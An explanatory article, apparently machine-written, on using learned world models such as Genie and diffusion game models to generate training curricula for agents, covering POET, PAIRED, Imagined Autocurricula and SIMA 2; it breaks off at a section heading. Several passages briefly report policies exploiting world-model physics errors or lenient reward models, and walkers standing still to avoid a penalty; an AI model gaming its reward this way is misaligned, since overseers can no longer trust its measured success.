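# World models as curriculum generators: generated tasks and environments for training and testing agents

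## What a world model is and how it can set tasks for an agent

A world model is a neural network that has learned to simulate an environment. It takes the history of a situation and an agent's next action, and predicts what the agent will observe. Its output may be a video frame, a reply from a website, or a compact numerical code that stands for either. Because the network generates this output, it can produce places and events that nobody built by hand. Researchers therefore use world models to create tasks for training and testing other AI systems.

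The term "world model" is used loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to predictive dynamics models, generative video models, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. The simulator sense is the relevant one for setting tasks, because the output has to change with the agent's actions. A robot cannot practise in a film of a kitchen, because the film plays the same way whatever the robot does.

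### Agents, policies and rollouts

An agent is a system that acts toward a goal, such as a robot arm, a game-playing program or a language model that operates a website. Its policy is the rule that maps the task and what it has observed to its next action. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The environment is everything that responds to the agent's actions. A reward is a number that measures success, and a rollout is one run of the agent in an environment, from start to end. In reinforcement learning, a training program collects many rollouts and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

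An agent needs many rollouts, but practice on real hardware is slow and expensive and may damage things, as Zhu points out. A real kitchen also cannot be reset instantly. The older solution is a simulator whose rules, physics and objects people program by hand. Such simulators have advantages that matter a lot in self-driving, but accurate ones are hard to build when many objects touch one another or when people are involved. A world model instead learns from recordings how an environment behaves. It also keeps this behaviour separate from the task. Oh (2026) notes in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that a learned model of an environment can be reused for a new task when the goal or reward changes, without relearning the dynamics.

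Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, write the probability of a whole generated trajectory, given its starting state, as a product. With N steps, it is

$$p(s_{1:N}, r_{1:N}, a_{0:N-1} \mid s_0) = \prod_{i=0}^{N-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\; T(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)\; R(r_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)$$

where s is a state, a an action and r a reward. The policy term π is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The transition term T is the probability of the next state, given the present state and the action, and R does the same for the reward. Only π belongs to the agent. In a real kitchen physics settles T; in a world model a network estimates it, and often estimates R too. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *From Masks to Worlds*, include a further learned term for when the run ends.

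Each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so mistakes accumulate. If each step had an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, a 40-step run would be entirely right only about two times in three.

### The parts of a task

A task consists of a starting situation, an instruction or goal, and a way of deciding whether the agent reached the goal. Running the task also requires dynamics, which determine what happens after each action. A generative model can provide any of these.

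Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, trained the policy of a robot arm that handles kitchen objects. Each task starts with a single camera image of a table and a text instruction, such as to put a carrot on a plate. The researchers created new scenes without rearranging a real table by using an image editor to add clutter, such as a toy dinosaur, to the images. A vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and words, can propose reasonable instructions for a scene. A video model supplies the dynamics by generating the next camera frames from the arm's commands, for up to 40 steps. The researchers then gave the finished video to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which scored it one for success or zero for failure. A model that judges recordings in this way is called a reward model.

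Each of these parts can fail on its own. The editor may put the plate out of reach, or the proposed task may need two arms. The video model may show the carrot melting into the plate. The reward model may mark a video as a success when the gripper closed on air. A task is invalid if the agent cannot do it as stated, if the scoring is wrong, or if it depends on events that could not happen in the setting it represents. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that in their own system the reward model can give false verdicts and policies can exploit the video model's physics errors.

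### Predicting each step or writing a program

Language models can supply dynamics too, in two ways. A language model can stand in for the environment and describe what happens after each action, much as a video model generates the next frame. It can also write a program, such as a small game, that then runs without the model. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) contrasts both approaches with its own, which generates playable game levels directly as pixels.

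A world model written as code applies the same rules in every run. If the code keeps a door locked until the player has the key, the door never opens without it, and a verifier (a second program that reads the final state) can check whether the door is open. The code may contain a bug, but the bug is the same in every run and someone can find it. A neural network does not guarantee this consistency. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), video models learn regularities, such as that objects fall and rigid bodies collide, but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints.

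A network can simulate a wider range of things than a program can, because it can reproduce much of what is in the recordings it was trained on, whereas a person or language model has to write everything a program contains. Bruce and colleagues trained one version of their model on videos of robots, and it learned to show how a bag of crisps deforms when a robot arm handles it, an effect few programmers would want to write by hand.

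### Why the choice of tasks matters

An endless supply of tasks is of little use by itself. Güzel and colleagues warn that data from a world model can be ineffective for training if nobody selects it, and the arithmetic of reinforcement learning shows why. Sharma and colleagues have the policy attempt each task eight times. The training program then computes an advantage for each attempt k, a number that decides whether the actions in that attempt become more or less likely:

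$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here r is the reward for the attempt, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If three attempts succeed, the mean is 0.375, each success gets an advantage of about +1.2, and each failure gets about −0.7, so the policy shifts toward the successful attempts. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The policy learns nothing from such groups, so the training program discards them.

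The researchers ran into this problem when they trained the same starting policy in a hand-built simulator for comparison. The policy completed most tasks so rarely that all-or-nothing scoring gave no usable signal, so they had to award partial credit.

A curriculum is the choice and order of tasks in training. An automatic curriculum adapts to the agent's progress, and its main purpose is to find tasks that the agent completes only some of the time.

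### From obstacle courses to generated worlds

Algorithms were generating tasks before video models were good enough to help. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) started a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground. An algorithm then altered the terrain at random, adding wider gaps, taller stumps, higher steps or rougher ground. It kept a new course only if the course's walker scored between 50 and 300, because courses outside that range were too hard or too easy to be worth the computing time. A score of 230 counted as solving the course. The algorithm also periodically tested each walker on the other courses and replaced a course's current walker if another did better.

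POET produced courses that direct training could not solve. On three of them, the best of five direct runs scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Those walkers had learned to stand still in front of an obstacle, which avoided the 100-point penalty for falling. POET's walkers scored above 230 on all three. Even a curriculum that led straight toward the target course failed on many of POET's challenges, which suggests that training on terrain outside that direct path helped.

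*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) made generating learning environments one of three pillars of a programme for producing general AI automatically. The other two were learning network architectures and learning the learning algorithms themselves. Clune, who had co-written the POET paper, acknowledged that POET's few numbers for gap width and stump height can never produce a door, a tyre swing or a game of chess. Clune called an encoding "Darwin Complete" if it can create any possible learning environment, and proposed neural networks as generators that might qualify. However, the space of all environments may be too vast to search, and the search may produce environments irrelevant to the real world. Clune suggested that it might help to keep the generator inside a physics simulator or give it data from the natural world, such as from the internet.

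POET's designers picked its thresholds by hand. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) replaced them with regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score on a task and the agent's score. They use "unsupervised environment design" for the general problem in which a developer supplies an environment with free settings, such as wall positions, and an algorithm picks the settings for training. Random picks rarely produce anything like a maze. An adversary that simply minimises the agent's score walls off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from an impossible maze. Such a maze has zero regret because no agent could do better, so an algorithm that seeks high regret gains nothing by building one.

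The best achievable score is usually unknown. The researchers' method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same maze θ:

$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P, \pi^A) = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

U is the total reward, π^P the policy of the agent in training and π^A the policy of the antagonist. The maze generator and the antagonist both learn to raise regret, while the agent in training learns to lower it. Suppose quicker solutions get a higher reward, with 0.9 for solving a short maze and 0.5 for solving a long one. An agent that fails both has a regret of 0.9 on the short maze and 0.5 on the long one. The generator therefore gains most from the easiest maze that the agent still fails, and once the agent masters it, the generator has to find a harder one. The regret estimate depends on how good the antagonist is, so a solvable maze that both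 agents fail gets the same estimate as an impossible one.

To measure transfer, or how far skill carries over to another environment, Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents in difficult human-designed mazes. In Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for agents trained with the score-minimising adversary and none for those trained on random layouts. In Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 per cent of trials, and the other two groups never reached the goal. PAIRED agents did best in both mazes but still failed in most trials.

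POET and PAIRED only chose settings for simulators that people had programmed. Google DeepMind's Genie also generated the dynamics. Bruce and colleagues trained it on 30,000 hours of internet video of 2D platform games. Given a single image, even a hand-drawn sketch, it produced a scene that a player could control with eight actions. It learned these actions from the videos, without any record of which buttons players had pressed. It kept only 16 frames in memory, ran at about one frame per second and could generate unrealistic futures.

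Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) moved on to 3D worlds with keyboard and mouse control in *Genie 2*, which they said could give future agents "a limitless curriculum of novel worlds." Most of their examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds, and the longest about a minute. In one demonstration, they generated a forest with a red door and a blue door, and told SIMA, a DeepMind agent that follows everyday-language instructions in 3D games, to open each in turn. The announcement gives no success rates and describes no agent trained in a generated world, so the curriculum had yet to be demonstrated. Its outtakes include a ghost that appears in a garden while the player does nothing, and a snowboarder who does parkour instead of snowboarding. Genie 3, which generates its worlds in real time, followed in 2025.

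### New to the agent or new to the world model

The forest with two doors was new to SIMA but probably not very new to Genie 2, which had learned from a large collection of videos. The case for generated tasks depends on that difference. Researchers usually call something "out of distribution" when it is unlike the data a given model was trained on, but the term hides the difference here because there are two models. Sharma and colleagues use it for instructions unlike those in the robot policy's training, while Bruce and colleagues use it for prompts, such as sketches and photographs, that are unlike the world model's game videos.

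A world model is best placed to set tasks in settings that are new to the agent but well covered by the model's own training data. For example, if a robot policy learned from demonstrations in one kitchen and a video model learned from recordings in a thousand, the robot has something to learn in most of those kitchens, and the video model has plenty of data behind its predictions. A galley on a rolling ship is new to both. The robot could learn a lot there if the predictions were right, but they are most likely to be wrong in such a setting. Sharma and colleagues set a similar limit on their own method, which requires a starting image close enough to the world model's training data.

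A world model is reliable only when both the scenery and the actions are familiar from its training data. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, consider driving models that learn from logs of human drivers. Such a model is reliable only for the combinations of observation and action that those drivers produced. If a policy swerves where no driver did, the model has to extrapolate. Engineers can specify the operating range of a hand-built simulator in advance. A world model instead has what Oefinger and colleagues call a training envelope, which is the spread of conditions in its data and has a statistical boundary.

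*WorldGym* (2025), the source of the video model in the carrot example, used a world model to estimate the success of a robot policy that had supplied part of the model's training data. On one set of tasks, the estimate came close to the true value. With random noise added to the policy's actions, the model significantly overestimated the policy's success. Strange actions tended to produce videos of success. Overestimates are worse than underestimates for training, because the training program reinforces whatever leads to success in the video. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a policy may learn to exploit visual artefacts or physically impossible contacts. An automatic curriculum can make this problem worse, because high regret may reflect a glitch that only the antagonist has learned to use rather than a real gap in skill.

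Accuracy on recorded data is therefore a poor guide to whether a world model is fit for training an agent. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), what matters is reliability in the states the policy visits. Unfamiliar inputs do not always lead to bad predictions, though. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) describes a robot world model whose videos stayed coherent when backgrounds and lighting changed, and with robot arms absent from its training. That evidence is qualitative, and a coherent video can still show the wrong outcome.

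Researchers can also widen the range of situations a world model handles reliably by training it on situations that are new to it. Sharma and colleagues ran policies on a real robot, collected around 100 runs for each of four tasks, and trained the world model further on the recordings. Oefinger and colleagues propose that simulators detect and refuse inputs outside their reliable range, but they note that no protocol yet does this reliably across different kinds of robot and vehicle.

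## Imagined Autocurricula: choosing training episodes inside a learned game model

In 2025, Güzel and colleagues tested a generated curriculum with a method they call Imagined Autocurricula (IMAC). They trained agents entirely inside a learned model of simple 2D games, let an algorithm choose the training episodes, and then tested the agents in the real games. Because the games are small, the researchers could measure the curriculum's contribution by switching it off while keeping the world model.

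### The games and the recordings

The games come from Procgen, a set of 16 introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). Procgen is designed to test whether an agent has learned a skill or only memorised its training levels. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, which determines the layout, the artwork and the position of obstacles. Agents train on some seeds and are tested on others. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents sometimes needed up to 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

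Güzel and colleagues used 200 training levels in each of five games. In CoinRun, the player runs right toward a coin, past saws, enemies and chasms. In Ninja, the player jumps between ledges and avoids bombs. In Jumper, a bunny looks for a carrot in an open landscape. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese, and in CaveFlyer, a spaceship flies through caves to reach a friendly ship. The researchers picked these games because earlier methods that learn from recordings had done badly on them, and because the reward comes almost entirely at the end. In every game except CaveFlyer, the agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and no points for anything else, so an average score of 5 means it finished half its levels.

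For each game, the researchers recorded 1 million transitions, or single steps, each consisting of a frame, an action, a reward and the next frame. A third came from expert agents, a third from agents about half as good, and a third from random play. This mixture imitates the uneven quality of internet video, but only loosely, because internet videos seldom record which buttons the player pressed. The experiment tests how much an agent can learn from a fixed set of recordings. It doesn't show that the method reduces the amount of real play needed, because the experts had trained in the real games until they stopped improving.

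### A frozen diffusion model as the game

The world model is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Its design follows DIAMOND, a system for Atari games that Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) presented in *Diffusion for World Modeling*. In training, a program takes a recorded sequence, adds random noise to the next frame and asks the network to restore it. The network learns to minimise

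$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| D_\theta\left(x^{\tau}_{t+1}, \tau, x_{\le t}, a_{\le t}\right) - x_{t+1} \right\|^2\right]$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the true next frame, $x^{\tau}_{t+1}$ is the noisy copy, and τ is the amount of noise. $D_\theta$ is the network's restoration, and $x_{\le t}$ and $a_{\le t}$ are the earlier frames and actions. When the noise is heavy, the copy contains almost no information, so the network must predict the next frame from the history and the latest action. To generate a new frame, the program starts from pure noise, which the network cleans up in several passes. IMAC uses five passes per frame and a history of four frames and actions.

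Many earlier world models compressed each frame into a short code. Alonso and colleagues worked with pixels instead, because compression can lose small details that matter to the agent. In Procgen, for example, a coin or an enemy takes up very few pixels. Their Atari agents reached a mean score of 1.46, where random play is 0 and a human player is 1, which was a record at the time for agents trained wholly inside a world model. A few games raised that mean, and the average over the middle half of the scores was 0.64.

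A second network predicts the reward and whether the episode has ended. It makes ten separate predictions, and the agent receives their mean. Güzel and colleagues trained both networks in about ten hours on one graphics card, then froze them.

IMAC freezes its world model, whereas DIAMOND's agent keeps returning to the real game to collect new data so that the world model can learn from its mistakes. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) suggests how much this difference can matter. In that study, policies trained inside the frozen final world models of five systems, including DIAMOND, did much worse in real Pong than the systems' original agents. The models had trouble with the ball. The comparison used only one training run per system. IMAC's recordings deliberately include bad play, which may better prepare a frozen model for an agent's early blunders,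 but neither paper tests this.

Each imagined episode starts from a recorded frame and runs for 5 to 22 steps unless the predicted game ends sooner. Alongside the policy, the agent learns a value estimate, V, which the curriculum depends on. V predicts how much reward is still to come from a given frame.

### Prioritized Level Replay

IMAC chooses episodes with Prioritized Level Replay (PLR). Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) introduced PLR in *Prioritized Level Replay* for games like Procgen, where a training program can request a level by its seed but cannot control what the level contains. PLR scores each level the agent has played and replays high-scoring levels more often.

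In IMAC, a "level" is a starting frame together with an episode length, because a world model has no seeds. Half the time, the algorithm draws a random length and a random frame from the recordings, runs the episode and scores it for a buffer of 2,500 entries. Otherwise, it picks an entry from the buffer and trains the agent on it. A replayed entry keeps its starting frame and length, but the agent has changed since the last attempt and may act differently. If it does, the world model generates different frames.

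The probability of picking entry l from the buffer is

$$P(l) = (1-\rho)\,P_S(l) + \rho\,P_C(l)$$

P_S favours entries with high scores, and P_C favours those that the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores describe an older version of the agent. IMAC sets ρ to 0.1, so P_S contributes nine-tenths of the probability. Jiang and colleagues based P_S on an entry's rank, and in their preferred Procgen setting the second-ranked level had about a thousandth of the weight of the first. The top level therefore kept coming up until the agent improved on it and its score fell.

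### The score, worked through

The score uses the temporal-difference error, which measures how far one step changed the agent's expectations:

$$\delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)$$

V(s_k) is what the agent expected before step k. The reward r_k plus the discounted value of the next frame is what it has reason to expect afterwards. A positive error means that things are going better than the agent thought. For an episode of T steps starting at s₀, the score is

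$$\text{score}(s_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\max(0,\delta_k)$$

The term max(0, δ_k) keeps positive surprises and sets negative ones to zero. The inner sum adds up the surprises from step t onward, giving later ones less weight. The discount factor γ is 0.985 and the decay parameter λ is 0.95, so each further step multiplies the weight by about 0.936. The outer sum and the division by T average the result over the episode.

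Suppose an imagined CoinRun episode ends after three steps, when the player reaches the coin and receives a reward of 1. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Step | V before the step | Reward | Error δ | Kept | Inner sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.106 | 0 | 0.529 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.565 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

At step 1, for example, the error is 0.985 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.191. The inner sum for step 0 is 0.936 × 0.191 + 0.936² × 0.4 = 0.529. The score is the average of the three inner sums, 0.50.

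If the player hits a saw at the last step instead, the last error becomes −0.6 and the score drops to 0.12. Jiang and colleagues' original formula gives the two endings almost the same score, 0.46 for the coin and 0.47 for the saw, because it averages the absolute values of the summed errors, so bad surprises raise the score as well as good ones. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) warns that this scoring can bias training toward high-variance policies, and recommends prioritising levels by regret.

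Positive errors are a practical substitute for regret, because an agent that does better than it expected has shown that a better result was available. An episode scores near zero if the agent has mastered it, since its expectations are accurate, or if the agent never finds a reward and has stopped expecting one. The highest scores go to episodes at the limit of the agent's ability, which Jiang and colleagues call threshold levels. A coin that the world model hallucinates also raises the score.

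It is not entirely clear what the researchers ran. The pseudocode in the appendix uses a simpler score, the plain mean of the positive errors, which would be 0.20 in the coin example. In the pseudocode, the agent also trains only on episodes from the buffer. The code would show what they ran, but the project page, *Automatic Curriculum Learning Through Imagined Rollouts*, lists it as "coming soon".

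### Results on unseen levels

Güzel and colleagues tested the agents in the real games, on levels absent from the recordings. They compared IMAC with six methods that learn directly from the same recordings. Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy the recorded actions, including many poor ones. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards, so it can favour the better actions, but the agent cannot try actions out during training.

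IMAC beat all six methods in every game. The table gives the best of the six for each game, along with two reference scores from other papers, both for Procgen's easy setting. The first is from a policy that Cobbe and colleagues trained with the screen blanked out. The second is from agents that Jiang and colleagues trained in the real games for 25 million steps, on 200 levels picked with equal probability.

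| Game | Blank screen | Best of the six | IMAC | Trained in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5 | 5.31 | 6.20 | 8.6 |
| Ninja | 3.5 | 4.33 | 5.15 | 6.0 |
| Jumper | 3 | 3.92 | 5.78 | 5.7 |
| Maze | 5 | 4.32 | 5.41 | 5.5 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.5 | 3.12 | 3.87 | 5.4 |

The gains over the best of the six range from 17 per cent on CoinRun to 47 per cent on Jumper. For Maze the paper reports 35 per cent, but the scores in its table, 5.41 for IMAC and 4.32 for Decision Transformer, give 25 per cent. The larger figure is close to the gain over behaviour cloning, which scored 4.03. Each result is a mean over only three training runs, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the gains because every gap is at least 0.75 points and the standard deviation of IMAC's runs is never above 0.22.

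IMAC's results look more modest when compared with those of a policy that cannot see the screen. That policy still solves about half the easy mazes, probably because many are tiny (they start at three squares by three). IMAC scores only 0.41 points higher than the blank-screen policy's easy-level score on Maze and 0.37 higher on CaveFlyer. Güzel and colleagues do not say which difficulty they used, though their 200 training levels match what Cobbe and colleagues recommend for the easy setting. If they used hard levels, the blank-screen scores would be 4 for Maze and 2 for CaveFlyer, and IMAC would look better.

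Random play is a lower baseline. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that researchers should measure it routinely, and finds that it scores 3.28 on unseen easy CoinRun levels. IMAC scores 6.20, which is well above random play but well below the 8.6 from training in the real game.

Jumper is the strongest result. IMAC nearly doubled the blank-screen score and matched agents that had practised in the real game.

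### What the curriculum added

The researchers also trained agents in the same world model without PLR. In one version every episode lasted 15 steps, and in the other the length varied at random between 5 and 22. On Jumper, agents scored 3.71 with the fixed length, 4.11 with random lengths and 5.78 with the full method. On Maze the scores were 3.92, 4.62 and 5.41. Comparing random lengths with the full method isolates the effect of the curriculum, which raised the score by 41 per cent on Jumper and 17 per cent on Maze. On Ninja it raised the score from 4.33 to 5.15.

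Without the curriculum, training in the world model had little or no advantage over the best of the six recording-based methods. Agents trained on fixed-length episodes did worse than the best method on all three of these games, while agents trained on random-length episodes tied with it on Ninja and did slightly better on the other two. This is good evidence that generated data needs selection.

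The reason selection helped so much is less clear. When Jiang and colleagues used PLR in the real games, Jumper's score rose only from 5.7 to 5.8 and Maze's stayed at 5.5. A likely reason for the difference is that the imagined episodes last only 22 steps. The carrot may be hundreds of steps away, and no agent could reach it in time from most recorded frames, so a randomly chosen episode often contains no reward. PLR can find the frames from which the goal is within reach. Once the agent has learned to assign those frames a high value, it can do better than it predicted by reaching them, which raises the scores of frames a little further back. On this reading, much of the curriculum's benefit comes from compensating for the short episodes. Starting episodes shortly before a recorded reward would be a simple way to test this, but the paper's comparisons don't include it.

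Güzel and colleagues also cite changes in episode length and return as evidence that a curriculum emerged. In CoinRun, PLR at first chose episodes about as long as random ones. After around 4 million of the 5 million training steps, it moved to much longer episodes, and the agent's return on them, relative to its return on random episodes, was lower than before. They read this as a shift toward harder tasks. The drop in relative return fits that reading, but the increase in length alone is weak evidence because the score formula is sensitive to length. If every step brings the same small positive error, a 22-step episode scores about 2.8 times as high as a 5-step one. If the only error is a single surprise at the end, the shorter episode scores higher. Some of the shift could therefore come from a change in how the errors were spread over the episode.

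### How new the imagined episodes were

Every episode began from a recorded frame, and how much new scenery the world model had to generate depended on the game. In standard Maze the screen shows the whole maze, so an accurate model only has to move the mouse around a maze already in the recordings. In Jumper and CaveFlyer the screen shows only part of the level, so the model has to generate whatever comes into view if the agent goes somewhere new. IMAC gained most in Jumper, which might be related, but its gain in CaveFlyer was ordinary.

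The world model also lacked the wider experience that makes generated tasks most promising, because it and the competing methods all learned from the same 200 levels. IMAC's advantage must therefore come from using the recordings better, above all by letting the agent try actions that nobody had recorded and see the predicted results. Güzel and colleagues hope that larger world models will add the wider experience, but their experiment does not test that.

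The test levels were new, but they came from the same generator as the training levels and had the same rules and goals. For example, an agent that learned to jump over saws in CoinRun faced saws in different places in the test levels. The experiment doesn't show that agents can transfer what they learned to a different game or to a setting outside games.

The curriculum also did not create any tasks. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) notes that PLR can only pick from levels that another process has sampled at random, and IMAC has the same limit. It can find a useful frame among a million recorded ones, but it cannot add a second bunny or make the carrot run away. Güzel and colleagues believe their work is the first example of open-ended learning in a learned world model. "Open-ended" seems too strong for a process that starts from a fixed set of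 frames and follows fixed rules.

Two papers apply similar methods to the world model, which IMAC froze. *PROWL* (2026), which cites IMAC, uses prioritised regret to train the world model. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) trains several models of the same environments and treats their disagreement as an estimate of error. Its curriculum then sends the agent to collect data to reduce the largest errors. In these systems, the agent practises where its world model is weak, whereas IMAC's agent practises where its own expectations are too low and relies on the model being accurate.

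## SIMA 2 in Genie 3: practising in photorealistic generated worlds

IMAC's world model had not been trained on wider experience that it could pass on to its agent. Google DeepMind has tried a more ambitious version of the idea with Genie 3, a world model that can generate a very wide range of settings from a description. In November 2025, its researchers reported that SIMA 2, an agent that had learned to act only in video games and research simulators, improved by practising in photorealistic scenes generated by Genie 3. The researchers called the result preliminary. One reason for caution is that the only scores came from Gemini, the family of Google models that SIMA 2 belongs to.

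### Genie 3: a world from a description

Genie 3 turns a written description or an image into a place a user can move around in. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) gives the example of a fast drone flight through an Icelandic canyon, between mossy rocks and above a river. The model generates the view at 24 frames per second and responds to the controls in real time.

Genie 3 generates each frame from the description, the earlier frames and the user's latest input. It doesn't need the explicit 3D representation that some other methods for exploring a scene on a computer require. If a user turns away from a temple and looks back a minute later, the model has generated about 1,440 frames by then and has a fraction of a second to recover from them what the temple looked like. Parker-Holder and Fruchter said that the model's visual memory extends back up to a minute and that its worlds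 stay largely consistent for several minutes. In one of their recordings, the trees beside a building look the same each time they come back into view.

Users can also change a running world by typing what should happen, such as a change in the weather or the arrival of a new character. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call these "promptable world events" and suggest that agents could use them to learn to handle the unexpected. A curriculum can vary much more this way than in POET, whose algorithm could only adjust a few numbers for gaps and stumps. For example, a street can be dry on one attempt and flooded on the next without anyone programming the water.

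The agent's own actions are much more limited. Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledged that agents can directly perform only a constrained range of actions, and that a world event is not necessarily something the agent does. They also listed trouble with simulating several independent agents, with reproducing real places accurately and with legible text. (Waymo has since built its own version of Genie 3 for driving.)

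The announcement included an early trial with SIMA. The researchers gave the agent several goals in each generated world, and it pursued them by sending navigation actions to Genie 3. Genie 3 received the actions but not the goals, which is important for any test because a simulator given the goal might simply generate a success. The researchers published recordings of the trial but no success rates.

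### What Genie 4 changed

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version on 27 October 2026, with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. Google opened it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). The main change for task generation is the addition of Gemini models, which, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, interpret the user's prompts, plan how events unfold and help to keep the simulation coherent. In principle, a user can ask for an event and let Gemini plan what follows.

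Google DeepMind says that objects and visual details in Genie 4 can still drift, more noticeably in longer runs, after several complex edits or when the user moves through a scene. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a visitor who turns a corner in a castle and comes back to find an extra tower. A film-maker could accept this, but if an agent had been told to return to the only tower, the extra one would make its task invalid halfway through.

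The worlds are also short-lived. Google DeepMind gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction. gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) puts the limit at roughly two minutes, up from one minute for Genie 3. But Parker-Holder and Fruchter had said that Genie 3 could run for a few minutes, so the one-minute figure may be a limit on the public product rather than on the model. With either limit, Genie 4 does not clearly run for longer than Genie 3 did in the laboratory.

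### How SIMA 2 learned to act

The SIMA Team (2025) built SIMA 2 on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast Gemini model. The agent receives screen images and an instruction, and it writes text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to the game's internal state, so it is easy to connect to Genie 3, a world model that also displays images and accepts keyboard and mouse input.

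Most of the training data came from people playing games. In one arrangement, a "setter" watched the screen and gave instructions, and a "solver" carried them out. The agent then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. People proposed most of these tasks after exploring the game from a random starting point, and the researchers removed any that a person could not finish within the time limit. The training covered seven commercial games and three research environments.

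Gemini's general knowledge was not enough without this training. On the team's automatically scored tasks in those ten environments, Gemini Flash-Lite without the extra training succeeded 3.2 per cent of the time, and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0 per cent. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and nearly as often as human players, but it scored about 15 per cent lower than the original model on a mathematics test and 20 per cent lower on a science test.

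### Task setter, agent and reward model

So that SIMA 2 could practise without people, the researchers used Gemini to set tasks in place of a person and to check results in place of a program.

One Gemini model, the task setter, is connected to the running environment and proposes an instruction that SIMA 2 can probably carry out from where it is. After SIMA 2 attempts the task, a separate Gemini model, the reward model, uses the video and the instruction to score the attempt from 0 to 100. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions, and 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the improved version produces the next batch of attempts.

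The researchers adjusted the rubric on a small set of recordings until its scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of them. They did not explain exactly how training uses the scores. It might, for example, discard low-scoring attempts or give better ones more weight.

The loop becomes an automatic curriculum when the task setter receives the agent's results and can then concentrate on weak skills. PAIRED and PLR find promising levels with a score calculated from the agent's rewards. SIMA 2's task setter instead relies on Gemini to judge what is achievable and worth practising, so it can propose goals that nobody had listed, which PLR cannot do. But Gemini may misjudge what is possible, and the SIMA Team described no check on its proposals like the earlier one, which removed tasks that people could not finish. Achievable tasks can also be too easy to teach the agent much, so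 the feedback on results is important.

### First test: a game that SIMA 2 had never played

The researchers first tried the loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game they had kept out of SIMA 2's training. ASKA only became available in June 2024, so it was a fairly new setting for Gemini as well. People with general gaming experience but no experience of ASKA succeeded on about 32 per cent of 25 sampled tasks at their first attempt.

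In the first experiment, SIMA 2 practised a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, with no task setter. The tasks included gathering berries, extinguishing a campfire, walking to a rain collector and opening the menu of a workshop hut. SIMA 2 initially scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks, but after several rounds of practice it did so on all of them. Its average score was then higher than that of people who had played the game for hours.

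These results show that SIMA 2 can learn from Gemini's scores without new human demonstrations. The comparison with people is weaker evidence, because the researchers tested SIMA 2 on the same tasks it had practised and used the same reward model to score both the practice and the test. The rubric also rewards directness, so an agent can outscore a person who completes the same task by a longer route.

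In the second experiment, the researchers added the task setter and told it to focus on skills that help a player progress, such as gathering resources, crafting and building. SIMA 2 struggled at first with ASKA's crafting menu, which is unlike those in the training games, but the task setter gave it extra practice and it eventually learned to use it. The researchers then started a new game and instructed the agent by hand, step by step, through ASKA's technology tree, where each item unlocks others. The agent got much further than the first SIMA or the original SIMA 2, and built a shelter within an hour.

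The shelter is better evidence than the scores in the first experiment, because the rules of a hand-built game, rather than a reward model that might be lenient, determine whether a player can build one. However, the result comes from one game, and people chose the instructions during the test. Unlike IMAC's designers, the researchers also did not compare their adaptive curriculum with a random choice of tasks, so the curriculum's contribution in ASKA is unknown.

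### Second test: from city streets to natural scenes

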